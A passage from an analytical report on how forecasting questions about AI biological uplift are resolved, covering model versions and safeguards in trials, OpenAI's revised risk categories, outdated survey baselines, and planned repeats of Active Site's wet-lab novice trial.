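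| A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613 | The weights, including trained refusals | Classifiers, standing instructions, tools |
| A dated snapshot, its safeguards and the testing dates | The whole tested configuration, if the description is complete | The product that people use later |

Researchers may identify some models more precisely than others within the same study. Zhang and colleagues specified the 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro when they tested models without human participants on the long virology task, but they gave only names such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro" for the models that participants used.

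A model's handling of harmful requests can also depend on how people reach it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled such requests more strictly on the claude.ai website than through the API, the interface that software developers use, when the developer had added no instructions. The website gives the model safety instructions in every conversation, and Anthropic found that such instructions also improved the handling of harmful requests in the 5.1 generation. The public can use both the website and the API, so "the public product" can mean at least two things. Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study used a platform that gave them access to several companies' models, and may not have met the same refusals as users of the companies' own applications.

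### What the reporting standards require

Two proposed standards would give resolvers more of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly for benchmark results in the reports that developers publish with their models, and includes preliminary guidance for human uplift studies. To meet its minimum requirements on model versions and safeguards, a developer must disclose:

- which versions it tested, and whether any was identical to the released one
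- whether each version had the full set of safeguards or a reduced one
- which safeguards were active in each evaluation
- whether the testers tried to get past the safeguards, or used a version modified to have fewer of them

For full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier or alternative version must also estimate how that version's capabilities differ from those of the released model. A short description in words is enough for this estimate. If refusals affected the results, the developer should disclose by how much.

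Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test language models. It covers the exact snapshot, the evaluation date, the access tier, the reasoning mode, and any tools or other software used with the model. They intend it to supplement existing standards, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, and to stand alone where none applies. It is still a draft open to comment. Few papers identify a snapshot or give a testing date, so following the checklist would remove many of the uncertainties that resolvers now face.

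Disclosing the model snapshot and a date would settle a disagreement among forecasters about which model a study used under the name "ChatGPT". The STREAM disclosures would settle whether participants had a version with its safeguards off.

Disclosing which version of a model was tested doesn't settle which version a forecasting question is about. Suppose the question is, "Will Anthropic report by the end of 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 gives experts at least 1.9 times uplift?" One forecaster points to the figure of 1.97 and expects a YES. Another objects that no participant used the released model. Anthropic disclosed that the trial used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot and explained why it considers that snapshot equivalent to the released model. This appears to meet STREAM's requirements on model versions, possibly for full credit. The forecasters agree on all the facts but still disagree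 about the resolution. Without the disclosure, the question would probably have resolved YES without objection.

When the question specifies a version, the disclosures determine whether the trial counts. The trial resolves the question YES if any Opus 4.5 snapshot with safeguards off is acceptable, but it does not count if the question requires the released snapshot with its public safeguards.

Both standards also depend on authors to report accurately. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their checklist covers only what authors state and cannot show whether undisclosed settings would have changed the result. A company may be unable to publish details that would help people get past its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* then lets the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute.

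Even a complete report from the testing date would not describe the public product on the resolution date. A resolver would need a record of every relevant change since the test to the model, its safeguards and the handling of blocked requests, and would then have to judge how much those changes affected uplift. System cards are not designed to provide this record. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 runs from 24 November to 5 December 2025 and consists of corrections and additions to the document.

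## A survey question whose risk category was rewritten before the deadline

Companies usually publish their own risk ratings when they release a model, so resolving a question about a rating does not require waiting months for a trial. But a company can change its rating system before the deadline. OpenAI did so in April 2025, partway through the year covered by a survey of AI forecasts. The survey's organisers first said they would be unable to resolve a question about dangerous weapons, but later resolved it YES.

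AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey had eleven optional questions: five on benchmark scores, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on the revenue of AI companies and one on public concern. Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

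### What the question meant

Respondents had to estimate the chance that OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The terms come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) for each of four categories: CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.

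"Pre-mitigation" means before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse to find the worst case it knew of, and then give the model a second, "post-mitigation" rating with safeguards in place. The question was therefore about the model's underlying capability rather than the public product.

A model was Medium on CBRN if it helped existing experts create a known threat. It was High if it did either of two things:

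- enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat
- gave enough help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a CBRN threat

The second condition describes uplift for novices. In a sample scorecard, OpenAI illustrated a Low rating with uplift studies in which students and specialists did no better with GPT and a search engine than with a search engine alone.

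The median forecast was 30%. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, read the reasons some respondents gave. Many of them doubted that a model could help develop a truly new threat and did not expect one to give novices meaningful help. Some may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk.

The two accounts of the survey disagree about the starting risk scores for OpenAI's o1-preview model. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI reported the reverse. The original system card (OpenAI, 2024) confirms Epoch AI's version, with scores of Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

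The mistake matters because the four questions were about whether new models would exceed o1-preview's ratings. If o1-preview had been Low on CBRN, a new model rated Medium would have exceeded it. If o1-preview had been Medium on cybersecurity, the survey's question about reaching "Medium or higher" in that category would have been YES from the start.

Even the correct rating gave forecasters little idea of how close o1-preview was to High. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, points out that evidence that the model helps trained experts does not show whether it could also help a novice.

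### How the category changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI rates o1-preview Medium on CBRN |
| 20 January 2025 | The survey closes |
| 7 February 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is revising its framework |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI describes its models as close to High in biology |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI replaces the framework |
| 8 May 2025 | AI Digest says the CBRN question will resolve AMBIGUOUS |
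| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in a new category |
| 31 December 2025 | The question's deadline |
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI reports the resolution as YES |

Respondents could have known that the definitions might change, because in 2023 OpenAI had called the framework a "living document" and its thresholds speculative. But the specific warning came 18 days after the survey closed, when OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would release a version with refined risk thresholds later that year.

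OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three main categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The level called High still exists, but its meaning changed:

| | CBRN, 2023 | Biological and chemical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices | Anyone with basic training can create a CBRN threat | People with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat |
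| Help for experts | Developing a new kind of threat also counts as High | Not part of High |
| Basis of comparison | Not stated for High; the Low level refers to existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Included | Moved to a separate research category with no High threshold |

Some of these changes make the High category easier to reach. Suppose that novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 20% with the late-2025 internet (including AI search), and 30% with a new model. The uplift ratio is 3 under the new comparison, which uses 2021 tools as the baseline, but 1.5 compared with the late-2025 internet.

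Other changes make the High category harder to reach. A model that helped experts invent a new threat but did little for novices could be High under the old definition but not the new one. The same is true of a model that helped only with radiological threats, the one area where Amazon's trial found material uplift.

OpenAI revised the framework partly because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies. A rating under the new version was therefore less likely to come with a new human trial, although the rating's definition still refers to what people can do with the model's help.

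The other three rating questions show how much depended on timing. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, rates the model Medium on autonomy. In February, OpenAI rated deep research, its tool for multi-step online research, Medium on cybersecurity. Both questions resolved YES, as did Metaculus's copy of the cybersecurity question.

OpenAI published the cybersecurity rating for deep research only seven weeks before the new framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI then stopped distinguishing between Low and Medium and no longer assessed persuasion under the framework. If deep research had come out in May, OpenAI could not have rated it Medium, and the cybersecurity question would have had the same problem as the CBRN question. The persuasion question, which required a High rating, resolved as N/A.

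### Ambiguous, then YES

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve AMBIGUOUS because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently. At that point, the decision did not affect whether anyone's forecast had been right, because the newest models, o3 and o4-mini, had not reached High in any category, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

That changed in July, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists both models among those that companies "proactively" released with stronger protections.

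Yet Epoch AI explains the YES by referring to GPT-5.2, which came out in December, not ChatGPT agent. It quotes the 2023 definition of High and concludes that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". This reads like a judgement about the model's capability under the old definition, but the question was about what OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI refers readers to the survey's page for the full reasoning, so Lifland may have had further grounds.

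On Metaculus, the same question stood at 27% in January 2025, with six forecasters, and at 40% in a copy from that July, with nine. A copy stored in July 2026 reportedly still showed 10% and no resolution, more than six months after the scheduled date. Forecasting was due to close on 31 December 2025, so the 10% probably dates from then or earlier. By then, OpenAI had been treating models as High for months. The remaining forecasters either thought this would not count or had stopped updating. It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved the question since.

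### Whether YES was right

The question did not mention a version of the framework, and biology was always the core of the CBRN rating. When OpenAI assessed o1-preview, it concentrated on biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry. The new category also uses biological tests as its main indicator. A model that let novices create a biological weapon would have been rated High under either definition, and forecasters were presumably trying to predict something like that. Resolving the question YES therefore keeps most of its original purpose, while annulling it would leave 421 people unscored on the survey's most direct question about uplift.

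One can also defend YES without deciding whether GPT-5.2 gave anyone uplift. OpenAI's ratings had always involved caution. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the test results, gave o1-preview the same ratings with and without safeguards "to err on the side of caution". Forecasters who knew this should have expected a precautionary High as one possible outcome.

But the wording supports annulment better. After April 2025, OpenAI no longer gave models a CBRN score, so it could not report the score that the question required. A YES would require the resolver to accept a different category with a different comparison, and to accept "treated as High" as equivalent to "scored High". Either step might be reasonable alone, but together they leave a good deal to the resolver's judgement. AI Digest had also already told readers in May to expect no answer. Survey respondents could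 not revise their forecasts after that, but people on the public platforms could, and some may have relied on that statement.

Under the Metaculus rules, "annulled" would also describe the problem more accurately than "ambiguous". It was clear what OpenAI had done, but the assumption that the CBRN category would last until the deadline had turned out to be false.

#### What a precautionary rating shows

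Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The model gives novices uplift.
- The company believes that it does.
- The company cannot rule it out.

OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent supports only the last of these. If a company applies its High safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a forecaster could be certain that a High rating was coming and still think the model probably gave no such help. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 raised the same problem, though Anthropic did publish a small human trial alongside them.

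A High classification made as a precaution is still some evidence of uplift. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had reported in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that several biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it expected them to cross the threshold soon. A company that adopts costly safeguards a few months later probably has test results that worry it. But those results can come from tests without human participants, which don't measure uplift.

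Epoch AI also concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology, but the question's resolution cannot establish that. Respondents may instead have judged the models correctly and misjudged how cautiously OpenAI would rate them. Active Site's later result does not settle which is true, because its participants had GPT-5 for less than a third of the sessions and never had GPT-5.2.

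#### The effect on forecasters' scores

The choice between YES and annulment makes a large difference to how good the forecasts look. One common measure is the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and lower is better. For a question that resolves YES, a forecast of probability p scores:

(1 − p)²

Cybersecurity and autonomy both resolved YES. Their median forecasts of 60% and 65% score 0.16 and 0.12. A 30% forecast for CBRN scores 0.49 if the answer is YES and 0.09 if it is NO.

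| Resolution of the CBRN question | Average Brier score of the median forecasts |
|---|---|
| YES | 0.26 |
| Annulled | 0.14 |
| NO | 0.12 |

Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The median forecasts score slightly worse than that with a YES on CBRN, and clearly better without that YES. One disputed resolution therefore changes whether the forecasts look better or worse than 50% answers, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and the survey had its own scoring method.

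#### The same definition with another resolver

A question writer can specify in advance which version of a definition applies. Manifold's market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the exact text of OpenAI's framework as of 19 December 2023 and counts a model's capability before safeguards. OpenAI's revision therefore did not affect it. The market's creator, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, promised to pick a winner once he was at least 90% confident that a model had met one of the thresholds.

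According to Epoch AI's account, GPT-5.2 apparently met the old CBRN definition by the end of 2025, but the market was still unresolved in a copy from April 2026. Mowshowitz may have wanted stronger evidence before resolving it, or he may not have reviewed it. Traders had already found the definition hard to apply. One asked whether instructions for making sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, would count, and Mowshowitz replied that they presumably would not.

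A question written for the new category had the same difficulty. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and covers the High and Critical levels for biological and chemical capability. Later that month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and rated it High as a precaution. In a copy of the question from November, its only forecaster still expected the first High in April 2026. That person may not have counted a precautionary rating as achieving the level, or perhaps nobody had looked at the question since July.

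### Baselines that were already out of date

Two other questions in the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was too low. One was about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The survey listed the best existing score as 35%, by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had recorded 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers did not know this during the survey. Epoch AI's later table of results still gives 35% as the score at the time of the forecast.

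The other question was about the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey's figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024.

| | Cybench | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the survey | 35% | $4.7 billion |
| More current baseline | 45% | About $6.4 billion |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | 62% | $16 billion |
| Result | 82% | $30.4 billion |
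| Respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result | 70% | 58% |

The last row covers respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the seven questions for which Epoch AI published this figure, these two had the lowest success rates.

By a rough calculation, the old baselines could explain about half of the error in the Cybench forecast. The median forecast was 27 points above the stated baseline. Adding 27 points to 45% instead would have given a forecast of 72% and cut the error from 20 points to 10. For revenue, the median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, still well below the result.

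These are upper estimates, because only some people start from the number in the question. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she must have made her revenue forecast by multiplying the baseline she was given. For Cybench, Epoch AI instead points to respondents who did not extrapolate the trend or who expected companies to keep high scores quiet. Both explanations could be true even if the old baseline also affected the forecasts.

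A baseline can also go out of date while people are forecasting. When the survey opened, the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of about 24%. That already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The organisers also updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey began, so on a coding benchmark some respondents reasoned from 55% and others from about 72%. Combining all the answers into one median mixes forecasts made with different information.

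For a question about uplift, the equivalent mistake would be to treat the last published trial's result as the current level. Trials usually appear many months after the models they tested, so a forecaster who starts from that result will often start too low.

### When nobody has tested the best model

Survey respondents forecast the best score by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems created by METR. A score of 0 matches the starting code for a problem, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. Their median forecast of 1.1 seems to have been almost exactly right, since the official answer was 1.13.

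The 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had evaluated them. The answer to a "best score" question is really:

reported best = highest score among the models that someone tested

This score can't be higher than the best that any available model would have achieved under the same conditions, and it is lower if the strongest model is missing. The forecasts may therefore have been too low, even though they look accurate when compared with the official answer.

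There was a second gap. The question was about all seven problems, but the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered only five. If a and b are the scores it would have had on the other two, the average for the full set is:

(5 × 1.13 + a + b) / 7

The average would be 1.09 if the score on both missing problems were 1, 0.95 if it were 0.5, and 1.24 if it were 1.5. The missing problems could therefore move the answer in either direction, while the missing models could only have raised it.

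Cybench had a similar gap, but it barely affected the score. The winning model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, or 82%. Adding the missing task would have made the score 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved it.

Missing models would be a more serious problem for a question about the highest uplift ratio in any trial by a given date. A company can run a benchmark on a new model within days, yet nobody had tested two of the leading models on RE-Bench by the deadline, and human trials cover far fewer models. If the highest published ratio were 1.8, a question about whether any model had reached 2 would resolve NO, although an untested model might have reached it. A published ratio of 2.3 would support a YES whether or not better models existed, provided the trial was sound.

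The organisers' survey for 2026 includes rules for some of these cases. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026* copies one of the survey's questions, about a benchmark that OpenAI runs on its own models. If a model comes out in 2026 and OpenAI tests it after the end of the year, Lifland may still count the result. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the latest official version applies. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous.

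Under the rule about the latest version, Lifland would have used the new biological and chemical category to resolve the CBRN question, but would still have had to decide whether a model that OpenAI treated as High out of caution had scored High.

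## Forecasts of a named test, a named trial and its repeats

A company can rewrite its own risk ratings, but it has much less control over a test or trial that other people run. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, experts estimated when AI would match leading virologists on a test. In another, experts predicted the results of Active Site's wet-lab trial.

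### A test that AI passed before the forecasts came out

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

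One scenario assumed that in the first quarter of 2026 AI would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 0.3% with no assumption about AI and at 1.5% in this scenario.

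Respondents also estimated when AI would reach that level, and the median answer was after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then measured how well the human teams did, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best one. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the Institute dates the model's performance to that month. The survey had closed by then, but the forecasts did not come out until July, about three months after o3 had reached the level they asked about.

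The Institute published the o3 result together with the forecasts, so readers could see that the timing estimates were wrong. It could do this quickly because a model can take a benchmark without human participants. An uplift trial that began when o3 came out would probably still have been under way in July. Measuring the virologists was slower, but researchers need to do that only once. Until someone had done it, nobody could have resolved a question about matching the best team, however good the models were.

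The 1.5% estimate was still useful after o3 had met the condition, but it does not mean that the risk is now 1.5%. Respondents who expected this ability after 2030 had to imagine a world in which it arrived by early 2026. AI would be progressing much faster in that world than they expected, so other dangerous abilities would probably arrive early too, whereas o3's result showed only that one model had passed one test.

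The Institute's later survey about the Active Site trial is consistent with this. It began in August 2025 or later, after the o3 result was public, and its median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the Institute surveyed a different panel and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

The estimates also depended on safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Readers cannot tell from a benchmark score alone whether these measures are in place.

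### A trial whose models and dates were already fixed

Active Site contacted the Institute in August 2025, the last month of its trial. Seventy-seven people then predicted the main result, the share of novices in each group who would complete the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

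| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The figures are medians, so the ratios give only a rough idea of how much uplift each group expected. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because people who do these procedures every day forget how hard they are for beginners. The groups were small, and the Institute found no statistical significance in any of the differences that it tested between them. But the groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of simulated resamples of the data.

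The forecasters' order of accuracy changes if the question is about the uplift ratio instead of the AI group's success rate. Virologists expected novices to do well with or without AI, and their forecast ratio of 1.33 was the closest to the actual 0.79. It was almost the same as the 1.32 that Active Site's researchers estimated by pooling data from all the tasks.

Much of the error was about novices rather than AI. Suppose a forecaster had known that 6.6% of the control group would succeed, and had still expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The forecast for the AI group would have been:

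6.6% × 2.25 ≈ 15%

That is still too high, but it removes more than half of the gap between 27% and 5.2%.

Because this question was about a specific study, it avoided most of the problems in the earlier cases. By the time respondents answered, the trial was in its final weeks or already over. They did not have to guess whether anyone would run a trial, which models the participants would use, or whether the safeguards would be on. The Institute could score the forecasts whenever the result arrived, so a publication delay could not turn a correct forecast into a wrong one.

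The arrival of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial did not invalidate the forecasts, because respondents were predicting how the AI group would do with whatever models it had.

The drawback is that the question doesn't cover later models. By the time Active Site published, even the newest model in its trial was more than six months old. A forecaster who thought AI would give novices little help in 2025 and a great deal in 2026 could have scored well, but the question would have tested only the 2025 prediction.

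It is easy to read too much into the trial's result. Three months after the initial survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the result. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction is reasonable, because the trial showed that the laboratory work is harder for beginners than most respondents had thought. But people in 2028 will be using models about three years newer than the ones in the trial.

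### What forecasters expected from a repeat

Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that researchers repeated the trial with updated models but the same design, tasks and sample size. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

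The 2026 forecast may be too low. Respondents did not have the analysis that Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026, which found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in the cloning task.

A single repeat would be a weak test of these forecasts. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 would have between 1 and 10 successes (1% to 13%) about 98% of the time. That range includes the forecast for 2030.

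A forecast for the AI group is also not yet a forecast of uplift, which requires a control group in the same trial. To find out whether newer models help more than the old ones did, researchers would have to calculate:

change in uplift = (AI 2026 − internet 2026) − (AI 2025 − internet 2025)

With groups of this size and success rates around 7%, the typical chance error is about 3 points in each of the four figures and about 6 points in the expression that combines them. The change would have to be roughly 12 points to be statistically significant at the usual level. The median respondent expected the AI group's success rate to rise by about 2 points.

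A large increase would be much easier to see, and respondents also estimated in advance what it would mean:

| Assumed success rate with AI in a future trial | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, with 5% in the control group | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Estimates of this kind make it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it. They are still judgements, and nobody can tell from a single year whether 0.3% or 0.7% was the better estimate.

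#### What has to stay the same

A comparable repeat has to use the same tasks, success thresholds, eight-week period and type of participant. The control group has to work without AI, even though AI is becoming part of ordinary internet use. The models have to change, because a second trial of o3 would only make the 2025 estimate more precise.

A forecasting question about a repeat of the trial needs a separate rule for safeguards. Participants in the 2025 trial used models with the safety classifiers turned off. If participants in a repeat used a public product that routes biology requests to a weaker model, that alone could keep the success rate low.

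Sample size matters if the question depends on statistical significance. A repeat with 350 people per group could confirm an effect that a trial with 77 would probably miss. The answer could then change from NO to YES even though the models were no more helpful.

The organisers cannot keep everything the same. Novices now have more practice with AI than they had in 2025, so a better result might come partly from the users. This matters for a question about how much the models have improved, but not for most questions about risk, since future attackers will have had the same practice.

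#### If nobody runs the repeat

The 7% forecast applies only if someone repeats the trial in 2026. If nobody does, there is no result to compare it with, and a forecasting site should annul the question. The question "Will a trial published in 2026 find a success rate of at least 10% with AI?" would instead resolve NO, and people might mistake that for evidence about the models.

Annulment is fairer, but it does not remove every distortion. Funders may be more willing to pay for a repeat when new models look much better on benchmarks. Repeats would then happen mainly in years when a high result was likely, and forecasters should allow for that.

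### The study Active Site scheduled for 2026

Active Site committed to "repeating and refining" the method in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its summary of the 2025 trial. It has since advertised for participants in two eight-week rounds, in its *Humanities Research Fellow* and *Research Protocol Technician*. Its leaders also refer to "a new 2026 novice uplift study" in MATS's *Active Site*, which describes a placement for trainee AI safety researchers. Searches in early December 2026 found no published results.

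| | 2025 trial | Summer 2026 round | Autumn 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 22 August | 26 June to 21 August | 24 September to 20 November |
| Daily session | Four hours | Four hours | Four hours |
| Tasks | The three core tasks and two others | Include DNA assembly, cell culture and inserting DNA into cells | The same |
| Groups | Internet, with or without AI | Internet, with or without AI | Internet, with or without AI |
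| Laboratory experience | Two weeks at most | Less than two weeks | "Limited" |
| Field of study | Half in biological sciences, 18% in humanities or other fields | Advertised to humanities students and graduates | Any, including biology |

The design is close enough to call this a repeat in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether it meets the conditions that Parry and colleagues set. Active Site told applicants that they would work alongside about 40 others. If that means 40 in each of the two daily sessions, a round has about 80 people and two rounds have about 160, close to the 153 in the 2025 trial. If it means 40 in the whole round, two rounds have about 80, roughly half the size of the 2025 trial.

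The participants may also differ. The humanities advertisement could be one of several for different backgrounds, but if the summer group consisted mostly of humanities students, its success rate might be lower than in 2025 regardless of what the models could do. Comparing the AI group with the control group would still be fair, because both would have the same kind of people. The change would therefore affect a forecast of the uplift ratio less than a forecast of the AI group's success rate, such as the 7% forecast.

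Neither advertisement identifies the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two weeks after the summer round began, and Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, between the two rounds. Unless Active Site fixed the list of models in advance, the result will again reflect a mixture of models.

With the same 180-day delay as the 2025 paper, results would appear around 17 February 2027 for the summer round and around 19 May for the autumn round. A question about "a repeat in 2026" would have to count repeats by testing date, because requiring publication by 31 December 2026 would probably exclude both rounds.

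A third advertisement, Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, is for biology students and graduates with at least three months of relevant research experience. Associates spend 12 or 16 weeks in late 2026 assembling DNA with AI tools such as Claude Code. Active Site does not mention a comparison group without AI, so this project may not measure uplift, and a resolver should not mistake it for the repeat.

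Between trials, Active Site also plans to combine the 2026 data with earlier studies and estimate how participants would have done with a different model. Researchers would check the method by predicting real results that they had kept out of the analysis. Active Site also plans a computer simulation of the laboratory that researchers could run on each new model soon after its release. If the predictions are accurate, forecasters will have an early indication of the next trial's result, but a question about a specific study would still need the trial itself to resolve it.

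### Trials every six months

In his account of the 2025 trial for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would continue to run benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still reliable. He does not think a trial for every release is feasible.

More frequent trials would reduce the age of the available evidence. Suppose researchers always publish six months after testing ends. With one trial a year, the latest published result comes from testing that ended between 6 and 18 months ago. With two trials a year, the range is 6 to 12 months. To go below six months, researchers would have to publish faster.

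Two trials a year, at $1.9 million each, would cost $3.8 million. METR compares the cost of one trial with the cost of leading biology benchmarks, which ranges from an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test to $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Rerunning a benchmark is cheap, but most of the biology benchmarks stop being informative within months, once models outperform experts on them. Companies could share the cost of the trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

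Righetti thinks finding staff is a bigger obstacle than finding money, especially staff who can organise a large laboratory study. The 2025 trial occupied four people for more than a year, so at that pace two trials a year would need at least eight people. Even if later trials go faster, some of the work will remain, such as finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversations.

The proposal also assumes that companies can act on a result after they release the model. If a trial shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them only while it controls access. A trial six months after release therefore comes too late for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

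For periods when governments or companies need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial, in which new participants keep joining and use the models available at the time. This would show a trend, but it would provide little data on any one model. Suppose that 300 people take part each year, half of them with AI, and that they start at an even rate. About 35 people would start with AI while a model was the newest for twelve weeks:

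150 × 12/52 ≈ 35

If each person takes part for eight weeks, only those who start in the first four weeks would finish before the next model appears. That leaves about 12 people, compared with 77 in the AI group of the 2025 trial. Researchers could still combine a whole year of results from the control group.

### A repeat that struggled to find people willing to work without AI

METR's research on software developers shows how a repeat can go wrong. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

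METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

| Trial | Effect of AI on the time a task took | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
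| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means developers were faster with AI. Both results from the second trial are negative, but neither rules out that AI had no effect or slowed developers down.

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. One developer from the original group was torn between helping the research and using AI. The developers who stayed away probably expected the most from AI, so the trial lost some of the people AI was most likely to help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment even harder.

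Those who did take part held back some of their work. Between 30% and 50% told METR (2026) that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is:

(6 × 10% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 30%

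If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%. The random assignment works for the tasks in the trial, but the tasks with the most uplift are missing.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than it estimated, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

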